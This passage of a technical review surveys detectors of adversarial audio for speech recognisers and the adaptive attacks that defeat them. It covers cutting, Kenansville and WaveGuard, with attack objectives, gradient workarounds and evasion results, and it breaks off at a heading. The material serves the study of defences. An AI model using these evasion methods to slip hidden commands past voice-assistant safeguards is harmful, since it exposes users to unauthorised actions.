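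The concatenation attack perturbs the two halves of a recording separately and then joins them. In one version, the first half is meant to be transcribed as the start of the target phrase and the second half as the rest. In the other, the first half is meant to be transcribed as the whole target and the second half as silence. Neither version worked. One clip's halves were transcribed separately as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined clip was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly the original sentence. The attacker had tuned each half in isolation, so joining them disrupted the perturbation just as cutting disrupts an ordinary attack.

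The combination attack is the serious one. It searches for a single perturbation that satisfies both conditions at once:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta,\,p) + \ell((x+\delta)_k,\,p_k)\big)$$

Here $(x+\delta)_k$ is the opening of the perturbed recording and $p_k$ is the matching part of the target phrase. When attacker and defender both cut at the halfway point, the AUC fell to 0.607 with WER and 0.518 with CER, which is close to guessing. When the defender cut at two-thirds instead, the AUC rose back to 0.957 with WER and 0.965 with CER.

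A defender can therefore choose the cut at random for each recording, between 20 and 80 per cent of the way through. An attacker can respond by planning for several cuts at once. The table gives the AUC with WER as the distance.

| Cuts the attacker planned for | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
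| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

Yang and colleagues stress that the attacker does worse at any particular cut as the list of cuts grows, and they call the random version robust in all cases. But in the right-hand column, the AUC fell with every cut the attacker added, from 0.889 to 0.734, which is already poor for a detector. The attacker's list also had no cuts before the halfway point, where half of the defender's random cuts would fall.

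### What the evaluation had missed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences. The defences' developers had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks. The cutting detector was the only one of the thirteen that did not involve images.

The combination attack had no limit on loudness and still did not always succeed, which made them suspicious. An attacker with no limit must succeed eventually, if only by adding enough noise to erase the original speech. A success rate below 100 per cent therefore pointed to a fault in the attack and gave little information about the detector.

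Tramèr and colleagues had two guesses about what was wrong with Yang and colleagues' combination attack. The first was that it uses one constant, $c$, for both losses, so the attacker cannot put extra weight on whichever condition is harder to meet. The second was that the attack software lowers the loudness limit by 10 per cent each time the recogniser outputs the target. That schedule was written for fooling a recogniser alone, and adding a detector could disrupt it in several ways. Tramèr and colleagues could not check either guess against the attack's code, which Yang and colleagues had not released. But their own attack worked with both losses weighted equally, so the single constant turned out to be harmless.

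Their attack is ordinary gradient descent on nearly the same sum:

$$\ell(x',\,p) + \ell\big(x'_{\mathrm{pre}},\; p_{1..l}\big)$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed recording, $x'_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is its opening, and $l$ is the number of characters that the recogniser currently outputs for that opening. The attack pushes the opening's transcript towards the first $l$ characters of the target phrase. It would be natural to push it towards the start of the current full transcript instead, since those are the two texts the detector compares. But early in the search the full transcript is still wrong. One loss would then pull the opening towards the target while the other pulled it towards a mistake. The full transcript will equal the target in the end, so the attacker can aim both losses at the target from the beginning.

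They also changed the attack to lower the loudness limit only once the recognizer transcribed the full recording as the target phrase and the opening as exactly the matching characters of that phrase. At that point the distance between the transcripts is zero, so no threshold can catch the recording without flagging everything.

To defeat the random cut, they required the attack to succeed at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the recording at once. They hoped that a perturbation that survived these three cuts would also survive the ones in between, and found that it did. Unlike the lists that Yang and colleagues had tried, the three points span most of the range from which the defender picks a cut.

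The attack produced its target transcript and fooled the randomised detector every time. Since an unlimited attacker should always succeed, Tramèr and colleagues treat the size of the perturbation as the real result. The median clip needed a peak change of 46 on the 16-bit scale of 65,536 levels, 12 per cent (1 dB) more than the 41 needed against a recogniser with no detector. Carlini and Wagner had needed perturbations about 10 dB larger to survive added noise and 15 dB larger to survive MP3 compression, so by this measure cutting is a far weaker transformation than either. Hussain and colleagues cite this result as showing that the detector is ineffective.

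The attacker probably needs little extra loudness because cutting a recording leaves every remaining sample intact and changes only the context. Once the attacker includes the shorter context in the search, there is little left to overcome. Rounding or compression, by contrast, destroys part of the perturbation, and the attacker has to make up for the loss with a louder signal.

Another attack, described by Zhang, Yan and colleagues in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, got past the detector without including the cut in its search. It limited the change to each sample to 20 per cent of that sample's value, so the perturbation rises and falls with the speech and almost disappears in the pauses, where listeners would notice it most. With the cut at the halfway point, the detector's AUC was 0.524 using WER and 0.507 using CER. One adversarial clip was transcribed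 as "transfer to bob ten dollars" in full and "transfer to bob" when halved. The attack was less reliable at other cuts, with a WER-based AUC of 0.770 at two-thirds.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in detection performance to the shape of the perturbation, but their comparison does not isolate its effect. They attacked Wav2letter+, a convolutional recogniser, while the figures they compare with their own, 0.930 and 0.933, are identical to those Yang and colleagues obtained on DeepSpeech. A convolutional network computes each frame's output from a limited stretch of audio around it, so removing the second half of a recording may hardly affect the output for the first half, and part of the drop could come from the recogniser. Testing Carlini and Wagner's attack on Wav2letter+ would have shown whether it did.

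### Kenansville: removing sound instead of adding it

All of these attackers wanted the recogniser to output a particular phrase. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, instead wanted to help dissidents whose phone calls a government automatically transcribes and searches for keywords. For that purpose, any wrong transcript will do. The title comes from a recording of the words "no evil" that a recogniser transcribed as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

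Their attack removes parts of the speech that listeners barely notice. It works as follows:

1. Break the recording into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. Discard every component whose strength falls below a cutoff.
3. Rebuild the audio from what remains and transcribe it.
4. If the transcript is still right, raise the cutoff. If it is wrong, lower the cutoff to restore some quality. Then repeat.

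Each round halves the range of possible cutoffs, so the attack needs at most 15 queries to the recogniser. It requires no knowledge of how the recogniser works. In a listening test with 61 people, average accuracy was 98 per cent on untouched passages of a phone call and 90 per cent on altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues report no significant difference, but they used a strict significance level of 0.01 and the p-value was 0.024, so the altered speech was probably a little harder to follow.

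The cutting detector was tested on 266 adversarial and 534 benign clips, using Google's speech recogniser, a cut at the halfway point and word error rate (WER) as the distance. The attack was not designed to evade the detector, yet the AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing.

Even that figure slightly overstates the detector's performance. Google's recogniser returned no text for 20 per cent of the adversarial clips, whether whole or halved. Two empty transcripts have a distance of zero, so the detector would have accepted all of these clips as benign. Abdullah and colleagues left them out because very noisy benign audio can also produce an empty transcript.

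The detector looks for a phrase whose transcription changes when the recording is cut, and this attack creates no such phrase. The attacker removes the weak components before the defender cuts the recording, so the opening is equally damaged with or without the rest. The recogniser is likely to make the same mistakes both times, and the detector counts matching mistakes as agreement. Measurements inside Deep Speech 2, a successor to Deep Speech, fit this account. Abdullah and colleagues found that the attack most changed the early convolutional layers, which work on short stretches of sound. The change was smaller in the recurrent layers, which combine information across the sentence.

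On other recognisers, the detector did better than guessing against Kenansville. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.78 over seven recognisers, with a range of 0.72 to 0.90. They used a harsh setting, in which the difference between the altered and the original audio peaked at more than 40 per cent of the speech's own peak. When speech is that badly damaged, the recogniser's confidence may be so low that even cutting the recording changes the transcript. The detector's AUC was 0.74 against an untargeted gradient-based attack, but only 0.55 against the untargeted genetic attack, on which noise flooding had also done little better than guessing.

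## WaveGuard: five transformations against attackers unaware of the detector

Cutting a recording short leaves the remaining sound exactly as the attacker made it. WaveGuard changes the sound itself. Hussain and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021, and it remains the fullest study of the transcript comparison test. They ran one decision rule with five different transformations, against four attacks on two recognisers. None of the four attackers knew about the detector. (Hussain and colleagues also wrote attacks that did, and those easily defeated three of the five transformations.)

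### Rounding, resampling and filtering

A sample in a 16-bit recording can take 65,536 values. Quantisation to 6 bits rounds these to 64 levels spaced 1,024 apart, four times the spacing that Yang and colleagues tried as a repair. Hussain and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's attack changes no sample by more than 100. A change of 100 pushes a sample over a rounding boundary about one time in ten, and smaller changes do so less often. Rounding therefore removes most of the perturbation and turns the rest into occasional jumps of 1,024. It also adds its own error of up to 512 per sample, about five times the attack's largest change.

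Speech survives the rounding because its amplitude is much larger than the perturbation's. Going by the paper's loudness figures, a typical clip peaks near 15,000, so its waveform still crosses almost thirty levels. Quiet passages cross fewer, and very quiet ones may round to silence.

Downsampling removes high frequencies. The detector reduces the recording from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000 (the paper's table prints "kHz" by mistake), then interpolates back up to 16,000. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so this removes everything between 3,000 and 8,000 Hz, and interpolation doesn't restore it. Telephone lines traditionally carried little above 3,400 Hz, and people still understood each other well enough. The loss mainly affects consonants such as "s" and "f", which have much of their energy at higher frequencies, but a recogniser can often identify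 them from the rest of the word.

The filter also targets frequencies, but it adjusts itself to each recording and turns sounds down instead of removing them. It first computes the spectral centroid, the average frequency of a frame weighted by strength:

$$c_t = \frac{\sum_f f\,|S_t(f)|}{\sum_f |S_t(f)|}$$

where $|S_t(f)|$ is the strength of frequency $f$ in frame $t$. The median of $c_t$ over all frames gives one number, $C$, for the whole recording. A high-shelf filter then turns down everything above $1.5\,C$, and a low-shelf filter turns down everything below $0.1\,C$. If $C$ were 1,200 Hz, the filters would leave the range from 120 to 1,800 Hz alone. The gain is −30, which in decibels means cutting the amplitude to about 3 per cent. The band that remains is centred on wherever this particular speaker's energy lies, so most of the speech stays at full strength.

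All three transformations depend on the perturbation being in the part of the audio they discard, and some attacks put it elsewhere. *ALIF* (2024), an attack on commercial speech platforms, concentrates its changes at the frequencies that matter for speech. In a small test with about ten spoken commands, 39 per cent of attempts still succeeded after downsampling to 12,000 Hz and 20 per cent after downsampling to 8,000 Hz. *PhantomSound* (2023), another attack on commercial services, reports that a low-pass filter made hardly any difference to it and that quantisation did not help, contrary to earlier work. Downsampling to 4,000 Hz stopped about 60 per cent of its attacks on IBM's and Amazon's services. Neither study ran a detector, but a command that survives the transformation produces the same transcript before and after it, so a comparison test would not flag it.

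### Rebuilding the speech from a reduced description

The other two transformations reduce the speech to a compact description of how it sounds, then synthesise a new recording from that description without using the original waveform.

One of them uses the mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has over time in each band of the mel scale. The detector makes the chart and then works backwards:

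1. Split the recording into short overlapping frames and break each into its component frequencies. Every component has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle the wave starts).
2. Discard the phases.
3. Merge the magnitudes into 80 mel bands and take logarithms.
4. Undo the logarithms, and estimate the original magnitudes from the 80 bands with an approximate inverse of the merging step.
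5. Estimate a set of phases that fits those magnitudes.
6. Convert magnitudes and phases back into a waveform.

Steps 4 and 5 produce estimates. For example, a frame of 1,024 samples has 513 frequency components, and many different sets of 513 magnitudes produce the same 80 band values. A common way to estimate the phases is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, described in *Catch Me If You Can* (2021). It starts with random phases, builds a waveform, and splits that waveform back into frequency components, which gives new phases and slightly wrong magnitudes. The algorithm keeps the new phases, restores the magnitudes it started with, and repeats the cycle a fixed number of times.

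Speech remains intelligible because the 80 bands keep most of what a listener or recogniser needs to tell sounds apart. The transformation discards the fine structure inside each band and the exact alignment of the waves, which a perturbation tuned sample by sample may well depend on.

Hussain and colleagues argue that passing audio through a mel spectrogram removes a perturbation because the reconstruction is inexact. The estimated magnitudes and phases distort the waveform enough that DeepSpeech computes different features from the rebuilt audio than from the original. This would explain why the transformation works even though any perturbation that fools DeepSpeech must already show up in the mel features it computes as its first step. On this account, the errors made in turning the spectrogram back into sound matter more than the spectrogram itself, and the paper's experiments with different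 numbers of bands fit that.

The fifth transformation is linear predictive coding (LPC), which rests on the same model of the voice as the Speex codec: a raw sound from the vocal cords, shaped by the vocal tract. It treats each sample as a weighted sum of the samples just before it plus a remainder,

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

where the weights $a_k$ describe the vocal tract and the remainder $e(n)$ stands for the raw sound. The order $p$ is the number of earlier samples used, here 20. For each window of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, the detector finds the 20 weights that make the average of $e(n)^2$ as small as possible. This is an ordinary linear regression. Successive windows overlap by half, so the description needs 20 weights for every 200 new samples.

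To rebuild the audio, the detector throws the remainder away and puts random noise $u(n)$ through the same filter:

$$\hat{x}(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, \hat{x}(n-k) + u(n)$$

It then adds the overlapping windows together. The output loses everything in the original waveform that the weights did not capture, including the pitch of the voice. Because its only source is noise, it should sound like a whisper, which people can understand because the shape of the mouth and throat still distinguishes one vowel from another. A perturbation survives only if it changed the weights, which Hussain and colleagues say requires an attacker to modify the phonetic content of the speech.

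### How much distortion is best

Each transformation except the filter has an adjustable strength, and Hussain and colleagues tested five or six settings of each against Carlini and Wagner's attack. For example, they varied quantisation from 4 to 16 bits and the sampling rate from 2,000 to 16,000 Hz. For most transformations, the AUC was highest in the middle of the range and fell towards both ends.

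Rounding a 16-bit recording to 16 bits, or resampling it at its own rate, leaves the audio unchanged. The two transcripts are then identical for every recording, benign or adversarial, so every distance is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. Slightly stronger settings change the audio but leave enough of the perturbation that the recognizer still transcribes the attacker's phrase both times.

Strong transformations greatly change both adversarial and benign transcripts. Downsampling to 2,000 Hz, for example, removes everything above 1,000 Hz, and few recognisers could transcribe ordinary speech from what remains. When both kinds of recording produce large distances between transcripts, no threshold separates them.

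Reconstruction from a mel spectrogram was the exception, because it worked over a wide range of band counts. Hussain and colleagues suggest that this is due to the phase estimation. Using more bands preserves the magnitudes better, but the phases still have to be estimated, so the transformation never becomes as weak as 16-bit rounding does. Mel reconstruction is therefore easier to deploy, since a poorly chosen number of bands does little harm.

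Prescott and colleagues later found that neural codecs also often work best at a middle strength, which depends on how many codebooks the codec uses in succession. They tested between 2 and 32 codebooks. The codec damaged the speech when it used few and reproduced the perturbation along with the speech when it used many, so Whisper often made the fewest errors in between. These results are word errors, not detection scores, but the two competing effects are the same.

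The best transformation setting in WaveGuard depends on the attack and the recogniser. A louder perturbation would need a harsher transformation to disrupt it, while a recogniser that handles distortion badly needs a gentler one. Hussain and colleagues chose their settings using only Carlini and Wagner's attack, then applied them unchanged to the other three. They describe a separate set of clips for fitting the thresholds but not for choosing the settings, so the scores on Carlini and Wagner's attack may be slightly too high.

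### Four attacks on 100 clips

The test used the first 100 clips of the Common Voice test set, which Carlini and Wagner had also attacked. For each attack, Hussain and colleagues made an adversarial version of every clip, then tested the detector on the 100 adversarial recordings and the 100 originals.

Three of the attacks were targeted, with the target drawn at random from four phrases: "browse to evil dot com", "hey google", "hey google cancel my medical appointment" and "this is an adversarial example". Carlini and Wagner's method attacked DeepSpeech and always succeeded. The other two, from Qin and colleagues (2019), attacked Lingvo. Their imperceptible attack hides the perturbation under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, which stop the ear from noticing it, and it also always succeeded. Their robust attack simulates the acoustics of different rooms during the search, so that the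 perturbation keeps working after small changes to the sound, but it reached its target in only 47 per cent of cases.

The fourth attack, which was untargeted, came from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019), published two years earlier by much the same team. It uses a single perturbation that spoils the transcript of almost any recording. An attacker can prepare the perturbation in advance and add it to live speech, whereas a targeted attack needs a new search for every clip. The search for the universal perturbation starts from silence and goes through a collection of training clips one at a time. If adding the current perturbation to a clip changes less than half of its transcript, the search uses gradients to find a small change that makes the correct transcript less probable, and adds that change to the perturbation.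 It then limits every sample of the perturbation to a fixed maximum size and moves on to the next clip.

With its maximum amplitude set to 400 on the 16-bit scale, about 30 dB below the speech, the perturbation fooled DeepSpeech on 88 per cent of clips that had not been used to compute it. An attack counted as successful if the character error rate between the transcripts with and without the perturbation was above 0.5. Hussain and colleagues used the same maximum but computed the perturbation from the 100 test clips themselves, and succeeded on 81 per cent.

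The table gives the AUC for each combination. The figure in brackets is the share of all recordings that the detector classified correctly, with thresholds fitted on other clips.

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, imperceptible | Qin, robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling to 6,000 Hz | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.91 (88%) |
| Quantisation to 6 bits | 0.99 (98.5%) | 1.00 (99%) | 0.93 (95%) | 0.92 (88%) |
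| Shelf filters | 1.00 (99.5%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.92 (86%) |
| Mel spectrogram, 80 bands | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.97 (92%) |
| LPC, order 20 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.91 (83%) |

The detector was nearly perfect on targeted attacks, and the choice of transformation made little difference. Each column covers 200 recordings, so 99.5 per cent correct means one mistake. The cutting detector's best score on Common Voice, against the same attack on the same recogniser, was 0.936, with the cut at the halfway point.

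The filter's score is surprising given the earlier result for one-word commands, where Rajaratnam and colleagues' band-pass filter missed three attacks in five. The attacks and recognisers both differed, so there may be several reasons, but one is probably the length of the output. A classifier that chooses among ten words changes its answer only when the disturbance is large enough to switch the whole word. A recogniser that transcribes a sentence outputs dozens of characters, and only about a third of them have to change for the detector to flag the audio.

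A hundred benign recordings are too few to establish how often the detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use. Even if the true false alarm rate were 3 per cent, which would be a nuisance in a voice assistant, a test of that size would show no false alarms about one time in twenty.

Hussain and colleagues also do not say whether the table includes failed attacks, which were 53 per cent of the robust attempts and 19 per cent of the universal ones. This could matter a good deal for the universal attack, but it hardly changes the conclusion for the robust one. If the failed robust attacks were included, four of the five transformations flagged them too, presumably because a perturbation that misses its target phrase can still produce a jumbled transcript that changes when the audio is transformed.

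### Why the universal attack is harder to catch

A targeted attack replaces the sentence with an unrelated one, so if the transformation disrupts the attack, nearly all of the text changes. The universal attack only damages the sentence, which Hussain and colleagues give as the reason for its lower scores. In one of their examples, DeepSpeech transcribed a benign clip as "why didn't o call you back" and the same clip with the universal perturbation as "there ae little ied ne callyuack". The beginning is unrecognizable, but four insertions turn "callyuack" into "call you back".

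Suppose a transformation worked perfectly and always brought back the original transcript. The distance the detector measures would then equal the damage the attack had done:

$$d\big(C(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\, C(g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}))\big) = d\big(C(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\, C(x)\big)$$

An attack that alters a fifth of the characters gives a distance of about 0.2, which is below every threshold Hussain and colleagues used, and no improvement to the transformation would fix that. The 81 successful universal attacks did enough damage to be caught in this ideal case, because success required a CER above 0.5 and the DeepSpeech thresholds were all lower. The 19 failed attacks did less damage and, if they were included, could account for all 16 of the detector's mistakes with the mel spectrogram, although some of those mistakes may have been false alarms.

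The universal perturbation is probably more robust as well. It may be up to four times as large as Carlini and Wagner's, and because the same signal has to work on every clip, it will be stronger than it needs to be on many of them. Neekhara and colleagues also tried it on a recogniser with a completely different design, based on WaveNet, and it still succeeded on 63 per cent of clips, so it may well survive some rounding too.

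The attacks in *Catch Me If You Can* were even harder for WaveGuard to detect, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.56, little better than guessing. They are untargeted and use the masking effect described above. One version deletes every component of the sound that a louder nearby component masks, and another amplifies the masked components to just below the level at which they would become audible. Either version can alter the whole recording or only the frames that affect the transcript most. The deletion attack works much like Kenansville, which also removes faint sounds and also evaded the cutting detector.

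The same study ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, but the target for each clip was the garbled transcript that one of the masking attacks had produced from it, rather than a phrase like "browse to evil dot com". WaveGuard's AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.99 or 1.00 in the original evaluation, which used the same attack method, recogniser and source of clips but targets much further from what the speaker said. The two studies may also have used different transformations, so the change in targets may not explain the whole drop. The comparison is still the best evidence that the detector responds more to how far the attacker moves the transcript than to the presence of a perturbation. *Catch Me If You Can* presents the result as a win for its own attacks, which gave lower AUCs, and suggests that WaveGuard detects added noise more easily.

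Similar transcripts can't fully explain how universal attacks evade detection, though, because these attacks can also evade a test that doesn't use text. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) attacked a classifier of spoken commands, using 800 benign and 800 adversarial clips. It compared the classifier's raw outputs before and after transformations including MP3 compression, 8-bit quantisation, downsampling to half the rate and added noise. This test had average AUCs of 0.87 and 0.81 on two standard attacks, but only 0.57 on the paper's own perturbation, which was designed to survive filtering. That perturbation transferred poorly to DeepSpeech, where it did about as much harm as random noise of the same loudness, so its success against a one-word classifier may not carry over to systems that transcribe full sentences.

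### When the speaker's words come back

Sometimes the second transcript differs from the first and is also correct. The table shows the recogniser's transcripts of one adversarial clip from each kind of targeted attack after four of the transformations.

| | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, imperceptible | Qin, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign transcript | i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about | this is no place for you | he did find it soon after dawn and not far from the sand pits |
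| Under attack | browse to evil dot com | hey google | hey google cancel my medical appointment |
| Downsampling | i'm sure i didn't know whenc set's talking about | this is no place for you | ah you hahogum he hath a home and not far called … |
| Quantisation | i'm sure i don't know what you' talking about | this is no place for you | hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment |
| Mel spectrogram | i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about | this is no place for you | lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment |
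| LPC | absure i don't know what you' talking about | this is no place for you | and when i had never he ankle a handful for my little appointment |

The transformations completely undid the imperceptible attack, and across all 100 clips they recovered the original transcript more accurately from it than from any other attack. Hussain and colleagues conclude that its perturbation cannot withstand even small changes. The perturbation is too quiet for a listener to notice, so it is very weak to begin with. After Carlini and Wagner's attack, the transformations recovered the sentence with a few letters wrong, except for the shelf filter, which produced nonsense resembling the attacker's phrase.

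With the robust attack, most of the second transcripts match neither the attacker's target nor the original sentence. The transformations damaged the perturbation too much for it to produce the target, but it was still strong enough to obscure the original. After downsampling, "and not far" remains from the speaker's sentence, while after the mel spectrogram and LPC transformations only the attacker's "appointment" is recognisable. A system that replaced the first transcript with the second would therefore output gibberish. Detection still works because the gibberish is very different from the first transcript, "hey google cancel my medical appointment".

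The quantised version is the dangerous one. "Hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment" keeps the whole command and spoils only the name. The two texts differ by six edits over 43 characters, so

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{6}{43} \approx 0.14$$

The threshold for quantisation on Lingvo was 0.26, so the detector would have let this clip through. Quantisation also had the lowest AUC on the robust attack, at 0.93, while the other four transformations reached 1.00. Rounding adds something like background noise, and a perturbation designed to work in different rooms probably survives that better than the loss of the upper frequencies or the phases.

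For the universal attack, quantisation and the mel spectrogram both produced the transcript "why didn't i call you back". This is more accurate than the transcript of the untouched recording, in which DeepSpeech transcribed "i" as "o".

Hussain and colleagues are more optimistic about recovery than Yang and colleagues, who found that quantisation and downsampling only partly repaired adversarial audio. But Hussain and colleagues also measured recovery more leniently, comparing the repaired transcript with the recogniser's transcript of the benign clip, mistakes included, whereas Yang and colleagues compared it with the words actually spoken.

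How much WaveGuard's processing restores a transcript depends on the attack. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the processing to clean audio before a small version of Whisper transcribed it. This cut the WER from 61 to 15 per cent for a standard gradient attack, and from nearly 100 to under 8 per cent for an attack designed to silence Whisper. On clean speech, the processing raised the WER from 4.8 to 6.8 per cent, so users would see about two more errors per hundred words even when no one was attacking.

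Liao and colleagues then tried their own attack, which converts speech into the internal features of a large speech model, alters those features, and generates new audio from them with a neural vocoder (a network that turns features into audio), without adding noise to the waveform. WaveGuard's processing lowered the WER only from 75 to 57 per cent, and the character error rate on Mandarin only from 72 to 70 per cent. Because the attacker's changes are part of how the speech sounds, a transformation chosen to preserve speech will tend to preserve them too. Liao and colleagues did not test detection. The comparison test could still catch the attack if the transcripts before and after processing differ, even if both are wrong. But it will miss the attack if the processing leaves the same mistakes in place, just as the cutting detector missed Kenansville.

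### What the second transcription costs

Hussain and colleagues timed every step on an Intel Xeon processor without a graphics card. Averaged over the 100 clips, one transcription took 2.54 seconds with DeepSpeech and 4.21 seconds with Lingvo. If the system transcribes the original and transformed audio in parallel, the transformation is the only added wait for the user. The last two columns give that added wait as a share of the normal transcription time.

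| Transformation | Time | Added wait, DeepSpeech | Added wait, Lingvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.001 s | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Shelf filters | 0.035 s | 1% | 1% |
| Downsampling | 0.148 s | 6% | 4% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.569 s | 22% | 14% |
| LPC | 0.781 s | 31% | 19% |

The two reconstruction methods are much slower than the rest, but even LPC adds less than a second.

The detector adds more computing than the waiting time suggests, because transcribing the original and transformed audio in parallel needs twice the computing power. A system without spare capacity has to transcribe one after the other. With DeepSpeech and the mel spectrogram, that takes $2 \times 2.54 + 0.57 = 5.65$ seconds, more than double the original 2.54. Adding a second transformation as a cross-check would require a third transcription.

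Pizarro and colleagues also object that transformations can leave audible artefacts. That is a fair complaint about systems that pass the altered audio on to a listener, but WaveGuard only transcribes the altered copy once and can then delete it.

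## WaveGuard against attackers who know the transformation

None of the attackers in that test tried to control the transcript of the transformed audio. An attacker who knows the transformation must make the recogniser produce the chosen command from the original recording and the same command, or nearly the same, from the transformed copy.

Hussain and colleagues built this attack themselves, giving the attacker full access to the recogniser, the transformation and its settings. They ran it on DeepSpeech with the same 100 clips and the same detection thresholds as before.

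### One perturbation for two transcripts

The search extends Carlini and Wagner's. Given a recording $x$, a target phrase $p$ and a transformation $g$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\,p) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The first loss pushes the recording towards the target phrase, and the second pushes the transformed copy towards it. The cap $\varepsilon$ limits the largest change to any single sample. Hussain and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight and dropped the first term of the objective, so only the cap kept the perturbation quiet.

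Each search ran for 5,000 steps. Whenever both transcripts matched the phrase exactly, the attack reduced the perturbation's limit by a fifth and continued, so an early success could lead to a perturbation much quieter than the original limit. If the attack never succeeded on a clip, the limit stayed the same.

Tramèr and colleagues used nearly the same sum against the cutting detector, with the shortened recording in place of $g(x+\delta)$. Gradients pass easily through cutting, but rounding blocks them, and getting them through voice resynthesis takes a lot of work.

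### Gradients through a staircase

Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change to each original sample would affect the loss on the transformed copy. By the chain rule, this is the product of two slopes. The first is the slope of the loss with respect to the transformed samples, which is computed through the recogniser's network. The second is the slope of the transformed samples with respect to the original ones. The graph of rounding is a staircase, flat except at sudden jumps, so the second slope is zero almost everywhere. The product is then zero too, which gives the search no direction.

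Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had published a way round this for images in 2018. The attacker runs the real transformation forwards, so the loss is correct, but on the way back replaces its slope with the slope of something smoother. The simplest replacement is to pretend that the transformation changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z\, \ell(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This estimate works for rounding because rounded values rise, on average, at the same rate as the original values. Using it, Hussain and colleagues defeated quantisation and the shelf filters with quiet perturbations. They needed loud perturbations to defeat downsampling, and they failed to defeat the mel spectrogram and linear predictive coding (LPC).

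The failure makes sense because LPC builds its output from fresh noise, so samples at the same position in the copy and the original have no particular relation, even though the two recordings sound alike. Mel reconstruction estimates new phases, which probably breaks the correspondence in a similar way.

Hussain and colleagues therefore wrote differentiable versions of these three transformations. They replaced resampling with linear interpolation, and mel reconstruction with a matrix multiplication followed by a fixed number of Griffin-Lim rounds, each made of ordinary arithmetic. For LPC, they solved the regression inside the gradient computation and fixed the random noise in advance, so the attacker knew which noise the detector would use. The forward pass still used the real transformation.

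### Three transformations fall and two hold out longer

The table gives the results, starting with the attack on a recogniser with no detector. "Peak" is the average size of the largest change to any sample, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767. The "before" and "after" columns give the share of clips that produced the exact target phrase before and after the transformation.

| Transformation | Cap | Peak | Loudness | Before | After | AUC | Caught of 100 |
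|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – | – |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 | 0–3 |
| Shelf filters | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 | 0–1 |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 | 91 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 | 72 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 | 68 |
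| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 | 45 |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 | 0 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 | 0 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy that Hussain and colleagues report over 200 recordings. At the same thresholds, the mel detector had made no mistakes in the earlier test of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so it raised no false alarms on the 100 benign clips. Its accuracy of 95.5 per cent at a cap of 500 means 191 correct decisions, 100 on benign clips and 91 on attacks. Quantisation had made three mistakes in the earlier test and the filters one. Those mistakes could have been false alarms, so the column gives ranges for these detectors.

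Downsampling, quantisation and filtering caught essentially no attacks when the attacker knew about them, though they caught at least 97 of 100 when the attacker did not.

The quantisation result also shows that attackers need less extra loudness than earlier work suggested. Yang and colleagues needed about 25 dB extra to beat rounding to multiples of 256, while Hussain and colleagues needed less than 9 dB to beat rounding to multiples of 1,024, which is four times coarser. Yang and colleagues had only allowed perturbations made of whole rounding steps. The later attack could use much smaller changes, with an average peak of 215, about a fifth of a step. It probably worked by nudging selected samples that already lay close to a rounding boundary, so that rounding turned each small change into a full jump of 1,024 in the transformed copy.

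The mel spectrogram and LPC transformations are harder to evade. To affect the transcript of the transformed audio, the perturbation has to change the mel bands or the vocal-tract weights, and small changes to individual samples barely alter either.

### What an AUC below 0.5 means

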